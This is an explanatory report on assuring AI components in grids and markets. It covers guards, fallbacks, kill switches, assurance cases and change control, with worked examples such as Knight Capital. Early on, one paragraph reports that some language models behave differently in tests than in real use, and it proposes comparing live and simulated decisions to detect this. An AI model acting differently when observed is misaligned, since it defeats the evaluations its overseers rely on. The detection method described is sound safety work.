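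Trials on the real grid avoid many of these errors, but they may not last long enough to include extreme conditions. If a dangerous cold spell comes once every five years on average, a six-month trial has only about a 10% chance of including one, and even less if it runs in summer. Testers can partly make up for this by simulating cold spells, as long as they change everything the cold affects, including demand, batteries, power stations and the price.

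Breeden cites evidence that some language models behave differently in tests and in real situations, which adds another difficulty when testing agents built on them. Testers could look for this by recording what an agent proposes on live data while it has no authority to act, then giving it the same data in the simulator. If the two sets of decisions differ more than repeated runs on identical data do, the simulator's results are poor evidence of how the agent will behave in the market.

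## Setting limits, guards and fallbacks

When joint tests leave doubts about what an AI component might do, engineers can restrict its actions. The charging company can't prove that its learned scheduler will never try to start 500,000 chargers in the same minute, but it can install a separate controller that passes on no more than 14,000 start commands a minute, or about 98 MW. The company then needs evidence about that controller, which is simple enough to check line by line.

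A *guard* is a simpler, separately assured mechanism that checks or limits what an AI component may do while it runs. A *fallback* is the behaviour a system switches to when the component is unavailable, uncertain or overruled.

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy wrote for the UK's nuclear regulator, describes three ways to bound a component's output. The output format can allow only a few values, conventional software can cap the output, or a physical stop can keep a valve from opening too far. If every output within those bounds is safe, the assurer no longer has to show that the component chooses well. Adelard points out that a random number generator would also be safe within such bounds, so the owner needs a separate reason for using AI.

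### Limits on size, rate and share

Four limits would suit the charger scheduler:

| Limit | Example | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Size | No more than 2,000 MW of charging at once | All 2,000 MW starting together |
| Rate | Demand rises by at most 100 MW a minute | Rivals adding their own 100 MW |
| Share | Each company gets part of a common allowance | Companies outside the agreement |
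| Random delay | Each charger waits for a random time before starting | A shared fault in how the chargers choose the delay |

If the chargers spread their starts evenly over 30 minutes, demand rises much more gently than if they all start at 2 am:

```
3,500 MW / 30 minutes = about 117 MW a minute
```

This still exceeds the 100 MW a minute that the company and the grid operator might set as the pass mark in joint tests. Spreading the starts over 35 minutes would just meet it. If two rivals of the same size follow the same price, the three companies must share that limit, so each needs 105 minutes to start all its chargers.

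Great Britain already requires random delay by law. Under *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021), a home charger normally waits for a random time of up to 10 minutes and must be capable of waiting up to 30. A 10-minute spread would still let the company's demand rise by 350 MW a minute. The 10-minute delay also doesn't apply to chargers that adjust their demand at the request of an energy supplier or network, according to the charger maker myenergi's *Smart charge point regulations explained*. A large central scheduler might qualify for this exception, although it is the kind of system that most needs a delay.

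Random delays work well with many chargers because the differences average out. With a 30-minute spread, about 16,700 chargers start each minute, and chance rarely changes their combined load by more than 2 MW. But if every charger runs the same random number generator from the same starting value, they will all choose the same delay and start together at, say, 2:17. Testing one charger would not reveal this fault, so the company should restart 1,000 chargers at the same moment and compare the delays they choose.

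Any of these limits can also block useful actions. In RAND's simulation of a grid, narrowing the AI-enabled operators' choices prevented the worst outcomes but also removed much of the benefit. A strict limit on how quickly charging demand may fall would be a mistake, because pausing the chargers quickly can help when a power station fails.

### A guard that acts in time

A fixed cap is often too crude, because an action may be safe in one situation and dangerous in another. The *Simplex* design, developed by the computer scientist Lui Sha, deals with this by combining a complex controller, such as an AI component, with a guard and a simple fallback.

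*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains guards and fallbacks using two programs that sort a list, a fast one that nobody can verify and a slow one that has been verified. A small verified program stops the fast one from adding, deleting or changing items, then checks that its result is sorted. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the answer is always correct and usually arrives quickly.

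In a power grid, a guard often can't tell whether a command is the best one. It can check whether the fallback would still be able to rescue the system afterwards. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *recoverable* if the fallback can keep the system safe from then on, allowing for the system's inertia. The guard repeats these steps:

1. It receives the action that the AI component proposes.
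2. It predicts what the action would do before the next check.
3. It asks whether the system would stay safe until then and still be recoverable at the end.
4. If both answers are yes, it lets the action through. Otherwise, it gives control to the fallback.
5. It returns control to the AI component only after the system has regained a comfortable margin.

Suppose a power line can carry 100 MW, and a learned controller can raise the flow by up to 4 MW a minute. The guard checks once a minute. After a switch to the fallback, power stations need two minutes to respond, during which the flow may rise by another 8 MW. The highest recoverable flow is therefore:

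```
100 - (2 x 4) = 92 MW
```

When the flow is 90 MW, the guard can accept a proposal to add 1 MW, because 91 MW is recoverable. It must reject a proposal to add 3 MW, even though 93 MW is still 7 MW below the line's limit. If the guard can't predict a proposal's effect, it has to assume the full 4 MW and switch whenever the flow exceeds 88 MW. A guard that waited to switch until the flow reached 100 MW would let it rise to 108 MW.

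Sha lists three properties to verify: faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the guard or the fallback, both run on time, and the fallback works despite every fault the engineers have assumed possible. Sha cites the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its sophisticated flight controller should stay within the range of conditions that a simpler controller, based on methods from the older 747, can handle.

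*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) explains that early Simplex designs left the fallback in control permanently after a switch. Its version can return control to the neural network and retrain it after a mistake. Retraining may prevent a repeat, but it also produces an untested network, so the assurance has to depend on the guard.

### How well the switch works

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) ran the most relevant test for power systems in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*. They trained a neural network to control the voltage from solar panels in a simulated microgrid, a small local grid that can run on its own. The voltage had to stay within 3% of 480 volts, and a conventional controller served as the fallback.

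The guard used a *barrier certificate*, a formula whose value is positive in states from which the fallback can keep the system safe. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the guard estimated the formula's next value and subtracted the largest possible error in the estimate. The fallback took over if the result was zero or less, or if the system might leave the range in which the estimate was valid. The guard returned control from the fallback only when the margin was large enough to last several steps at the current rate of change, because otherwise the two controllers could keep swapping control.

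Damare and colleagues then replaced the neural network with a deliberately bad controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the guard switched at 492.1 volts on average, just below the limit of 494.4. This was about three steps, or 9 milliseconds, before the voltage would have exceeded it, so little of the safe range went unused. In ordinary runs the guard never had to act. With the microgrid connected to the main grid, the neural network brought the voltage to its target in 68 milliseconds, compared with 102 for the conventional controller.

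The guard's small margin of 0.46% requires an accurate model. The voltages in the two models used for this work differed by at most 0.08% in the grid-connected setup, well within that margin. Messages to and from the neural network took 4.34 milliseconds, so its commands arrived one step late. An assurer would need to check that the margin covers such delays on real equipment. The experiments also tested only one guarded device, so they provide no evidence about hundreds of guards switching together.

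Simplex has competitors, which Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, compare:

| Design | What it does with an unsafe proposal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Gives control to the fallback | Switches too early if engineers can prove only a small recoverable range |
| Safety filter | Changes the proposal as little as possible | The calculation may run late, and control can flicker near the limit |
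| Blending | Gradually gives the fallback more influence | The two controllers can cancel each other out |

Jäger and colleagues reduce early switching by giving the guard several fallbacks and having it calculate the recoverable range for current conditions. On a mobile robot, this calculation took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. An assurer has to plan for the worst time, which was nearly 150 times the average but still less than 10% of the time available.

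Engineers may not need to prove in advance that the fallback is safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace that proof, which allows a neural network to serve as the fallback. But the checks must finish in time, and they add computation when the system has the least time to spare.

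### When the guard has to see

Bloomfield and Rushby favour guards because a guard only has to check the situations that occur, rather than every situation that could occur. The strongest arrangement uses a guard that contains no AI. For example, a conventional navigation system can keep an AI-controlled drone inside a permitted area, whatever commands the AI gives.

A guard for a self-driving car needs the positions of pedestrians, and finding them may itself require AI. Bloomfield and Rushby use the fatal Uber crash in Arizona in 2018 to illustrate the danger. The car's sensors first detected a woman walking with a bicycle 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then kept changing its classification of her, mostly between vehicle, bicycle and other, and never determined her path. A perfectly reliable guard using the same information would have had no path to check either.

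Engineers can instead give the guard its own simple sensors, such as radar connected to an emergency brake. But conventional emergency braking misses many hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which current systems helped somewhat with rear-end collisions but not at all with sideways collisions at junctions. A simple guard may also brake hard for a cardboard box that the main system has correctly identified as harmless.

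The proposed solution borrows the layers of protection used in nuclear power stations: a control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range, and a shutdown system acts as a last resort. In a car, the middle layer could use AI to spot the box early and change lanes, so that the emergency brake would rarely have to act. Suppose the middle layer deals with 95 of every 100 dangerous situations. Passengers experience only five emergency stops, but the assurer still judges the brake as if it had to handle all 100, because nobody has assured the middle layer to the same standard.

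Stopping isn't always safe. During the San Francisco blackout, for example, robotaxis stopped and waited for remote staff. An assurer has to identify a safe fallback for each place where the component might need one.

Perception is often less of a problem in power and finance. A guard can measure the chargers' demand with a meter, and a trading guard can count orders. A demand forecast is harder to judge, but conventional software can check whether the temperature is within the range of the training data and whether the forecast differs greatly from demand in the same hour last week. The network's own confidence score is a weaker check. Adelard warns that such scores depend on the component they are supposed to monitor, and that engineers shouldn't use them as probabilities. For a credit model, no quick check can show whether an applicant will repay a loan in five years, so a limit on total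 lending may be more useful than a guard on each decision.

### Limits for a whole grid or market

Limits on single components can't guarantee that the whole system stays safe, so grids and markets also have system-wide limits. If a grid loses too much generation, its frequency falls. *Automatic load shedding* then disconnects groups of customers in steps until supply and demand match. In continental Europe, the first mandatory step comes at 49 Hz, below the normal 50 Hz. Load shedding protects against a shortage whatever caused it, but it could not stop the Iberian collapse, which high voltage had started.

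Flexible demand can make load shedding less effective than planned. Suppose an operator expects the chargers to reduce demand by 600 MW when the price jumps, and load shedding to remove another 2,000 MW. If the 2,000 MW already includes the chargers' 600 MW, the total reduction will be 2,000 MW instead of 2,600 MW. The operator can check for this overlap by recording how much demand remains on each circuit after the chargers pause. When power returns, the chargers need to restart gradually.

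Markets use *price bands*, which block trades too far from a recent price, and *trading halts*, which stop trading after a large move. With a 10% band around $100, a faulty program can't sell at $40. A halt gives people time to find buyers, check for errors and obtain cash. In the 2010 flash crash, a five-second halt helped stop the fall.

However, a trading halt can hasten the selling it is supposed to prevent, which economists call the *magnet effect*. Suppose trading stops when prices have fallen by 5%. A fund that planned to sell over the whole afternoon may sell everything when they have fallen by 4.5%, because it fears being unable to sell later. If enough funds do this, they push prices to the threshold.

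Market-wide trading halts have had mixed results. In January 2016, China introduced rules that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On two of the first four trading days, the fall reached 7% within minutes of reopening, and regulators suspended the scheme. In the United States, a 7% fall stopped trading for 15 minutes on four days in March 2020, and prices never fell far enough to reach the next threshold, at 13%. An industry working group that included the exchanges concluded in 2021 that these halts appeared to have calmed the market.

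China's thresholds were much closer together, which probably gave traders more reason to rush. But the two markets differed in many other ways, and nobody knows how prices would have moved without the halts. A regulator could get more direct evidence by running the same simulated traders with and without a halt at 5%, then comparing how fast they sell when the market is down between 4% and 5%. Any simulated traders that learn need to train with the halt in place, because they may learn that selling early is profitable.

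### Switching off trading agents

In June 2026, Breeden asked whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She argued that regulators should now consider both whether each firm uses its own models well and whether the financial system can observe and contain what these models do together. The Bank of England is exploring such safeguards but has not announced a rule.

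In February, members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium discussed how AI agents may act too fast for existing procedures, which pass a problem up through several people before anyone stops the system. For example, if a program sends 1,000 orders a second and a supervisor needs 30 seconds to react, 30,000 orders will have gone out, so an automatic cap on orders would have to act first. Some members thought firms may need circuit breakers designed for particular high-risk uses.

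Members also worried that a kill switch could stop something essential, such as payments. If the switch stops a trading program after it has bought shares but before it has sold futures to offset the risk, the firm keeps that risk. A firm should therefore test its kill switch in a simulated market while the program has trades half finished and payments due, and check that staff can complete or cancel them without the program. It should also test restarting, since orders that build up during a halt could all go out when trading resumes.

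### Different models, same mistake

Organisations can use different models or suppliers to avoid all failing together, but even a small share of failures with a common cause takes away most of the benefit, as the example of the 20 banks showed.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that varied systems are generally more reliable than a single one, but it is hard to show how much the variety helps in a particular case. Proving that two systems fail independently would take as much testing as proving that the pair almost never fails. Some situations, such as a pedestrian being thrown under a car's wheels, are also hard for every model, and adding models doesn't make them easier. The AI Consortium raised a similar concern that firms' systems could suffer related failures even when the underlying models differ.

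The benefit depends on the kind of failure:

| Problem | Does a different model or supplier help? |
|---|---|
| One supplier's servers fail | Yes, if the other supplier uses different servers and power |
| One model has a programming error | Usually, if the models don't share code |
| Both models learned from the same incomplete data | Very little |
| Every scheduler correctly follows the same low price | No, because the models need different responses or a common limit |

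Using different models can also create disagreements that someone has to resolve. If one model predicts 40,000 MW of demand and another predicts 43,000 MW, preparing for the higher figure may be better than using the average. For safety, a second system with a different job is often more useful than another model doing the same job. A meter that enforces a 100 MW limit doesn't predict the price, so it can't make the scheduler's forecasting mistakes.

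### When the protection causes the trouble

A fallback that works for one unit can be dangerous when every unit uses it at once. Suppose a charger starts immediately if it loses contact with the company, so that its owner doesn't wake to an empty battery. If the company's cloud host fails at 6 pm, when 300,000 cars are plugged in and waiting, the chargers add 2,100 MW to the evening peak. It would be safer for each charger to follow the last schedule it received, then choose a random start time during the night.

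The company can test this by cutting the connection to 5,000 waiting chargers and measuring demand over the next minute. If demand rises by 35 MW, the same fallback would add 2,100 MW across 300,000 homes. Before trying this on the real grid, the company should simulate it with every charger disconnected, including those with older software, which may respond differently.

The fallback for many AI components is a person. Adelard explains that conventional software usually can't do the component's job, or the owner would have used it instead. But people can become overloaded, and Breeden considers it unrealistic to rely on a person to oversee every action an AI agent takes.

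Suppose a bank has 20 staff who can each review 12 unusual payments an hour, so together they can review 240. On a normal day, the bank's AI agents refer 200 payments an hour to them. If that rises to 600 during a crisis, 360 payments are waiting after the first hour. The staff could avoid the backlog by spending two minutes on each payment instead of five, but they might then skip most of the checking.

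Before relying on its reviewers, the bank should give them three times the normal number of cases for several hours, with known errors hidden among the cases. It should measure how many of those errors they catch and how long cases wait. It also needs a rule for payments that nobody reviews in time, because either approving or blocking them all could do serious harm.

Guards can also trip when nothing is wrong. If a guard checks the grid once a second and gives a false alarm once in a million checks, it will trip falsely about 32 times a year. If a real emergency occurs once a year, only about 3% of its trips will be justified, and staff may start to ignore it or switch it off. False trips do more harm when many sites use the same setting, as when data centres in Virginia all disconnected from the grid after a series of brief voltage dips.

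Engineers can test for this by replaying a year of ordinary disturbances in a simulation with every guard active, and counting how many guards trip and how much power they disconnect together. They then need to replay real emergencies, because a less sensitive guard may act too late. If no setting passes both tests, a faster fallback may help. On the 100 MW line, cutting the power stations' response time from two minutes to one would let the guard wait until the flow reached 96 MW instead of 92 MW and still act in time, so it could ignore more harmless rises.

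## Writing the assurance case and keeping it valid

An assurance case organises the assurer's material, which may include test reports, proofs, simulation results and a list of limits. It starts with a claim about the whole system and works down to the evidence. A regulator who receives the same material without this structure can't tell which result supports which conclusion, or how much would change if one of the results were wrong.

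Bloomfield and Rushby call their version *Assurance 2.0*. They think the main hazards in assurance are complacency and confirmation bias, the habit of noticing only what supports a belief, so their method makes people look for reasons the case might be wrong. Both were among the first to propose structured safety cases, and they argue for the new method from experience. They give no figures showing that it prevents accidents.

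### A case for a learned voltage controller

In an invented example, a company wants to run the same learned controller at 40 solar farms. Each controller sets how much reactive power its farm absorbs, between 0 and 10 Mvar. Absorbing another 100 Mvar lowers the region's voltage by 2 kV. A conventional software guard at each farm keeps the farm absorbing at least 5 Mvar whenever the voltage is above 415 kV.

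Assurance 2.0 builds every argument from five kinds of step:

| Step | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "The controllers are safe" becomes a claim about the voltage after a particular fault |
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into smaller ones | The company makes separate claims about one controller, its connections and all 40 together |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim with one that is easier to support | A claim about the real grid becomes a claim about a simulator, if the simulator is accurate enough |
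| Calculation | Works out one value from others | An engineer adds up the possible rises in voltage |
| Evidence incorporation | Attaches a result to a claim | A record of relay settings supports a claim about when plants disconnect |

The company's precise claim is that if any one power station suddenly disconnects, the voltage will stay below 435 kV and settle within 30 seconds. The limit is 435 kV because some nearby plants may disconnect above it. The company splits the claim into four:

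| About | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One controller | It chooses a suitable setting within two seconds | 3,000 independent simulated disturbances without a failure |
| Its connections | Its readings are less than half a second old, and nearby plants stay connected up to 435 kV | Measured delays and relay settings from every site |
| All 40 together | The voltage stays below 435 kV even if they all make the same mistake | Tests of the guard, and the calculation below |
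| All 40 together | The voltage settles within 30 seconds | 300 co-simulation runs without a failure |

The largest power station absorbs 200 Mvar, so losing it raises the voltage by 4 kV. The worst mistake the 40 controllers could make together is to drop from 10 Mvar to the guard's minimum of 5, which also removes 200 Mvar:

```
highest voltage before the loss       424 kV
loss of the largest power station      +4 kV
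all 40 controllers drop to 5 Mvar      +4 kV
highest voltage afterwards            432 kV
```

This result holds regardless of how well the company trained its neural network. The guard limits how far the controllers can move but doesn't stop them from swinging back and forth, so the claim about settling still depends on the training.

Bloomfield and Rushby want each step to be *deductive*, meaning that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true. The company therefore needs a *side-claim* that its four claims cover every way in which the controllers could affect the voltage. Without it, the main claim could be false even if all four were true.

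### How much a test result adds

A passed test may add very little to a case. Suppose the assurer thinks there is a 50% chance that the voltage will settle with all 40 controllers running. The company could test one controller on its own or all 40 together:

| Test | Chance of passing if the claim is true | Chance of passing if it is false | Assurer's confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One controller | 99% | 90% | 52% |
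| All 40 | 99% | 10% | 91% |

The first test is nearly useless for this claim because a bad design would probably pass it too. It could still be good evidence for the claim about a single controller. Under Assurance 2.0, the assurer considers how much each piece of evidence changes their belief, and whether it would also fit the opposite claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby also separate a measurement from the conclusion it is meant to support. The company measured the voltage settling in 300 simulated runs. The useful claim is that the voltage will settle on the real grid, so the case also needs evidence that the simulator reproduces past disturbances.

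The finished case should state how safe the system is and how confident the assurer is in that answer. For example, "fewer than one failure in 1,000 disturbances" describes safety, and "95% confident" means the assurer expects to be wrong about such statements one time in twenty. A reader who sees only the failure rate may think it is more certain than it is.

### The gap in the case

In Assurance 2.0, a recorded doubt is called a *defeater*. It can apply to any part of the argument, including a piece of evidence or a side-claim. The assurer keeps it in the case after answering it, so that a later reviewer with the same doubt can find the answer. The voltage case has three:

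| Doubt | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The farms may stop absorbing reactive power when low prices make them cut their output, as plants in Spain did | Engineers cut the output to zero at three farms with the same equipment, and they kept absorbing | Answered |
| All 40 controllers may misread the same unusual disturbance | The guards keep the voltage at or below 432 kV | Answered |
| A rival will soon install its own learned controllers at 30 nearby wind farms | The rival hasn't shared its software or settings | Open |

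The rival's farms can also absorb up to 10 Mvar each. If they all stopped at the worst moment, the voltage would rise by another 6 kV, to 438 kV. The grid operator could allow for this by keeping the voltage before a fault below 421 kV instead of 424 kV.

But the two kinds of controller might still respond to each other and keep the voltage swinging for minutes. No sum of maximum values can rule this out, so someone has to test them together.

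Bloomfield and Rushby allow a finished case to contain a doubt only if somebody has accepted it as a remaining risk. The solar company shouldn't accept this risk on its own, since a mistake could disconnect other companies' plants and cut off their customers. Until somebody runs the joint test, the company can limit its claim to times when the rival's controllers are off.

People easily overlook doubts about their own work, so the method also uses *counter-cases*. The company could ask a separate team to write the best argument that its controllers will cause a disconnection. That team might point out that all 300 joint runs used the same simulator, which the company's own engineers adjusted.

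Full cases can be very long. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that evaluators add a short *sentencing statement* for the people who will use the system. Here it might read: "The system is suitable for up to 40 farms while the voltage before a fault is no higher than 424 kV. It has not yet been tested with other learned controllers in the region."

### Who can make the system-level claim?

Neither the solar company nor its rival can close the gap, because neither has the other's controller. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes this situation in products built on large language models. The paper uses "cascade" more broadly than engineers do, to mean the combined effects of components that alter each other's inputs or behaviour, whether or not anything fails.

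In their example, an employee tells a company's mental-health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service then classifies the case as a crisis, and a moment of stress leads to a formal report. Several organisations may have supplied these parts, and each can usually see and control only its own.

Neumann and Singh argue that existing audits tend to miss such effects. Audits of a single model leave out the other components, while audits of the finished product may detect a problem without finding its cause. Publishing the model doesn't solve this, because the software around it can remain hidden. Their paper is conceptual, with no measurements of these effects and no examples from infrastructure. But knowledge is divided in much the same way on a grid, where the controller's supplier knows the training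 data, the solar company knows the local settings and the grid operator knows the voltage.

There are three plausible owners for a claim about the whole system:

| Candidate | What it already has | What it would need | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| System operator | A model of the grid, live measurements and some control over connections | Working copies of the controllers, relay settings and notice of updates | It may not know what software runs behind a connection |
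| Regulator | Legal power to demand information from many companies | The same data, plus simulators and staff who can use them | It would have to judge its own claim |
| Joint body | Members who know their own components | The same data, plus secrecy rules and the power to stop a member's controller | Companies can refuse to join |

For a power grid, the system operator is the best choice because it already has the grid model and has to deal with the consequences if the controllers behave badly. The regulator can require companies to supply the missing data, and can independently check the operator's work. The check matters because an operator has an interest in blaming the connected plants when something goes wrong, as the arguments over the Iberian blackout showed.

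Financial markets have no such operator. An exchange sees the orders on its own market, but only supervisors can require many firms to disclose their holdings, models and suppliers. A central bank or market regulator would therefore have to make the claim, and it would need to run the firms' trading programs together.

Neither arrangement fits city streets well. A city knows where the ambulances are, and a robotaxi company knows how many cars its remote staff can help. A joint body could combine this information, but it would need the authority to limit a fleet.

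Companies can contribute to a joint test without revealing everything. The rival could give the grid operator a sealed copy of its controller that runs in the simulator but hides the code. The operator would connect 30 copies of it to the solar company's 40, run the same 300 disturbances and tell both companies whether the voltage settled. If it didn't settle, the operator would need more information to find out why.

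Neumann and Singh recommend methods for tracing data as it passes between components. On the grid, each controller could record the time, the voltage it read, its software version and the setting it chose. If the voltage swung every eight seconds, engineers could compare the records by time and see which controllers changed their settings just before each rise.

### Changes that reopen the case

The voltage case applies to one version of the controller, 40 farms and a particular set of neighbours. The company should decide in advance which changes will reopen it:

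| Change | Measure to watch | Evidence to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | Software version at every farm, and differences between old and new outputs on 1,000 recorded disturbances | Tests of one controller, and joint tests with old and new versions mixed |
| Growth in share | Number of farms using the controller | The 432 kV calculation, and joint tests with the new number |
| New neighbour | The grid operator's list of automatic controllers in the region | Joint tests that include the newcomer |
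| Changed market rule | How quickly the farms' combined output changes | The search for hazards, and joint tests with the new timing |
| Drift in inputs | Share of readings outside the range of the training data | Tests of one controller on recent data |

Each measure needs a threshold. For growth, every new farm adds 5 Mvar that could be lost at the wrong moment, which raises the calculated maximum voltage by 0.1 kV. That maximum would therefore reach 435 kV at 70 farms. The company might reopen the case at 50 farms, which leaves time to run the tests before the margin is gone.

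A market rule can matter even if it isn't about voltage. If prices start to change every five minutes instead of every hour, the farms may adjust their output 12 times as often, and a disturbance could begin before the last one has settled. *Drift* is a gradual change in the controller's inputs. For example, the midday voltage may rise slightly each year as more homes install solar panels, until the controller regularly receives values that were rare in its training data.

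If the case links each result to the claims it supports, an engineer can find the claims that a change affects, and the company doesn't have to start again each time. Retraining the model would reopen the claims about one controller and about settling. It wouldn't affect the relay settings or the 432 kV calculation, as long as the guards stay the same.

Software can help keep an assurance case up to date. Bloomfield and Rushby took part in a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, that automatically fed new test results into assurance cases. Some tools are still at an early stage, but Bloomfield and Rushby believe much more automation is feasible. A tool can mark a claim as out of date as soon as somebody changes the model, though a person still has to judge whether the new evidence is good enough.

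The evidence an update needs also depends on how easily the company can reverse it. A bad update to one farm can lower the region's voltage by about 0.1 kV, and staff can restore the old version, but a bad update to all 40 at once can lower it by 4 kV before anyone reacts. Updating a few farms at a time is therefore safer, but old and new versions then run side by side, so the company has to test that mixture too.

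Good records can also help a company after something goes wrong. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) notes that NERC's penalty guidelines take into account whether a company had a compliance programme and whether it self-reported the violation.

### Knight Capital's missing update

One of the best-known failures of change control happened at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, on 1 August 2012. The software that caused it did not use AI.

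Knight used a program called SMARS to divide large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and send them to the market. Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that a technician installing new code missed one of the SMARS servers. No second technician checked the work, so that server kept its old code.

The old code had once counted the shares already bought or sold so that the server would stop when it had filled the parent order. Knight had since moved that feature to another part of the program and never retested the old code. The New York Stock Exchange then introduced a programme for retail orders. According to UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*, orders eligible for this programme triggered the defect, and the router could no longer detect when it had filled an order.

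Suppose a parent order is for 1,000 shares and the server sends child orders of 100 shares each. It should stop after ten. If it doesn't track how many it has sent and sends 100 orders a second, it will send 270,000 in 45 minutes, for a total of 27 million shares.

Knight's router sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and nearly bankrupted the firm, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). According to the official order, quoted by Courthouse News, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold in 80 stocks, and sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought in another 74. It lost over $460 million.

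| What went wrong | Check that could have caught it |
|---|---|
| One server kept the old code | Compare the versions on all the servers before trading starts |
| Nobody retested the old code after moving the count | Test everything that the change could affect, or delete the old code |
| A new exchange programme triggered the defect | Send test orders of the new kind through every server |
| The router kept trading | Stop it when child orders exceed their parent |

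The last check doesn't require anyone to foresee the fault. If Knight's unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they increased by about $148 million a minute. A separate program set to stop trading at $50 million would have done so after about 20 seconds. The law firm WilmerHale similarly advises trading firms, in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, to have controls that halt a system when its own behaviour becomes abnormal.

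The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2013) found that Knight had inadequate safeguards and had not properly reviewed whether its controls worked. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under its 2010 market access rule.

The company with 40 voltage controllers could make the same mistake by updating only 39 of them. Comparing version numbers would reveal a missed site, but a learned controller can also behave differently because of a local setting or a change in how the software prepares its readings. The company should give every controller the same 100 recorded disturbances after each update and compare the outputs. If one farm's controller outputs 3 Mvar where the other 39 output 8, staff can keep it out of service until they know why.

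### The toolkits of 2026

Several organisations are preparing tools that could make assurance cases easier to write. In August 2026, EPRI launched SAFERai.power, a project to help utilities decide whether an AI system is ready for use.

According to EPRI's *SAFERai.power*, the central document will be an AI System Risk File, which records a system's purpose, data, limits, test results, incidents, and the changes that require a new assessment.

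EPRI separates the supplier's evidence from the utility's. A supplier can show that a forecasting product works as described, but the utility has to show that it has set the permissions correctly and trained its staff. A separate register will list each system's dependencies, which would help an assurer find components that rely on the same supplier or data.

The project has more than 25 founding members. T&D World lists NERC, the grid operators PJM and MISO, many utilities, Microsoft and NVIDIA among them. The group therefore already has much of the knowledge needed for a system-level claim, but its task is to write templates and tools, and it has no authority over a grid. Members pay between $15,000 and $40,000 a year and each contribute about 80 hours of expert time.

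Most of the work is still ahead. EPRI plans to run pilot evaluations in the second half of the first year, release version 1.0 with safety case templates in the following six months, and release the full open-source toolkit in 2028.

RAND Europe is working with the UK's AI Security Institute on a way to monitor AI across whole sectors. Its report, *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure*, describes a framework, still in development, that measures how much a sector uses AI, what could make that use fragile, and how well organisations have prepared for failures. The detailed evidence comes from energy and water, with further analysis of food and telecommunications. A regulator could use the framework to find that, say, 12 water companies depend on one supplier, and would then have good reason to test what happens when that supplier's model fails.

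The Adaptive AI Governance Framework for the Electric Sector (AAIGF-E) is a more detailed checklist. *AI Governance · OT/ICS Security · Critical Infrastructure*, by Suhail Ahmad Rana, presents it as 111 controls in 11 areas of risk, designed to supplement NERC's cybersecurity standards. Rana published the original paper in April 2026 as a preprint on SSRN, which doesn't formally peer-review papers. He argues that no mandatory standard covers drift, the integrity of models or their influence on grid operators. He offers advice and pilot assessments based on his work, but reports no results from a utility that has used the framework.

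Grid companies that are still choosing an AI project can use Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026*. It takes them through six areas of readiness, such as data and skilled staff, then helps them choose safeguards based on the possible consequences of a failure. In Britain, Ofgem proposes good-practice guidance in *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector* and asks for comments on the idea.

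| Tool | Main use | Stage | Describes a test of several AI components together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFERai.power | Evidence about one AI system at one utility | Launched in August 2026, full toolkit due in 2028 | No, but it will record dependencies |
| RAND Europe's framework | Monitoring AI risks across sectors | In development | No, but it could show where one is needed |
| AAIGF-E | Checklist for AI on the high-voltage grid | Preprint | No |
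| INL's workbook | Deciding whether a company is ready for AI | Published | No |

SAFERai.power comes closest, since EPRI cites the spread of effects between connected systems as one reason for the project. But its test methods are still to come. The solar company could already organize its evidence as a risk file, with the supplier's tests in one part and its own relay settings and delays in another. It would still have to persuade its rival and the grid operator to run the 70 controllers together.
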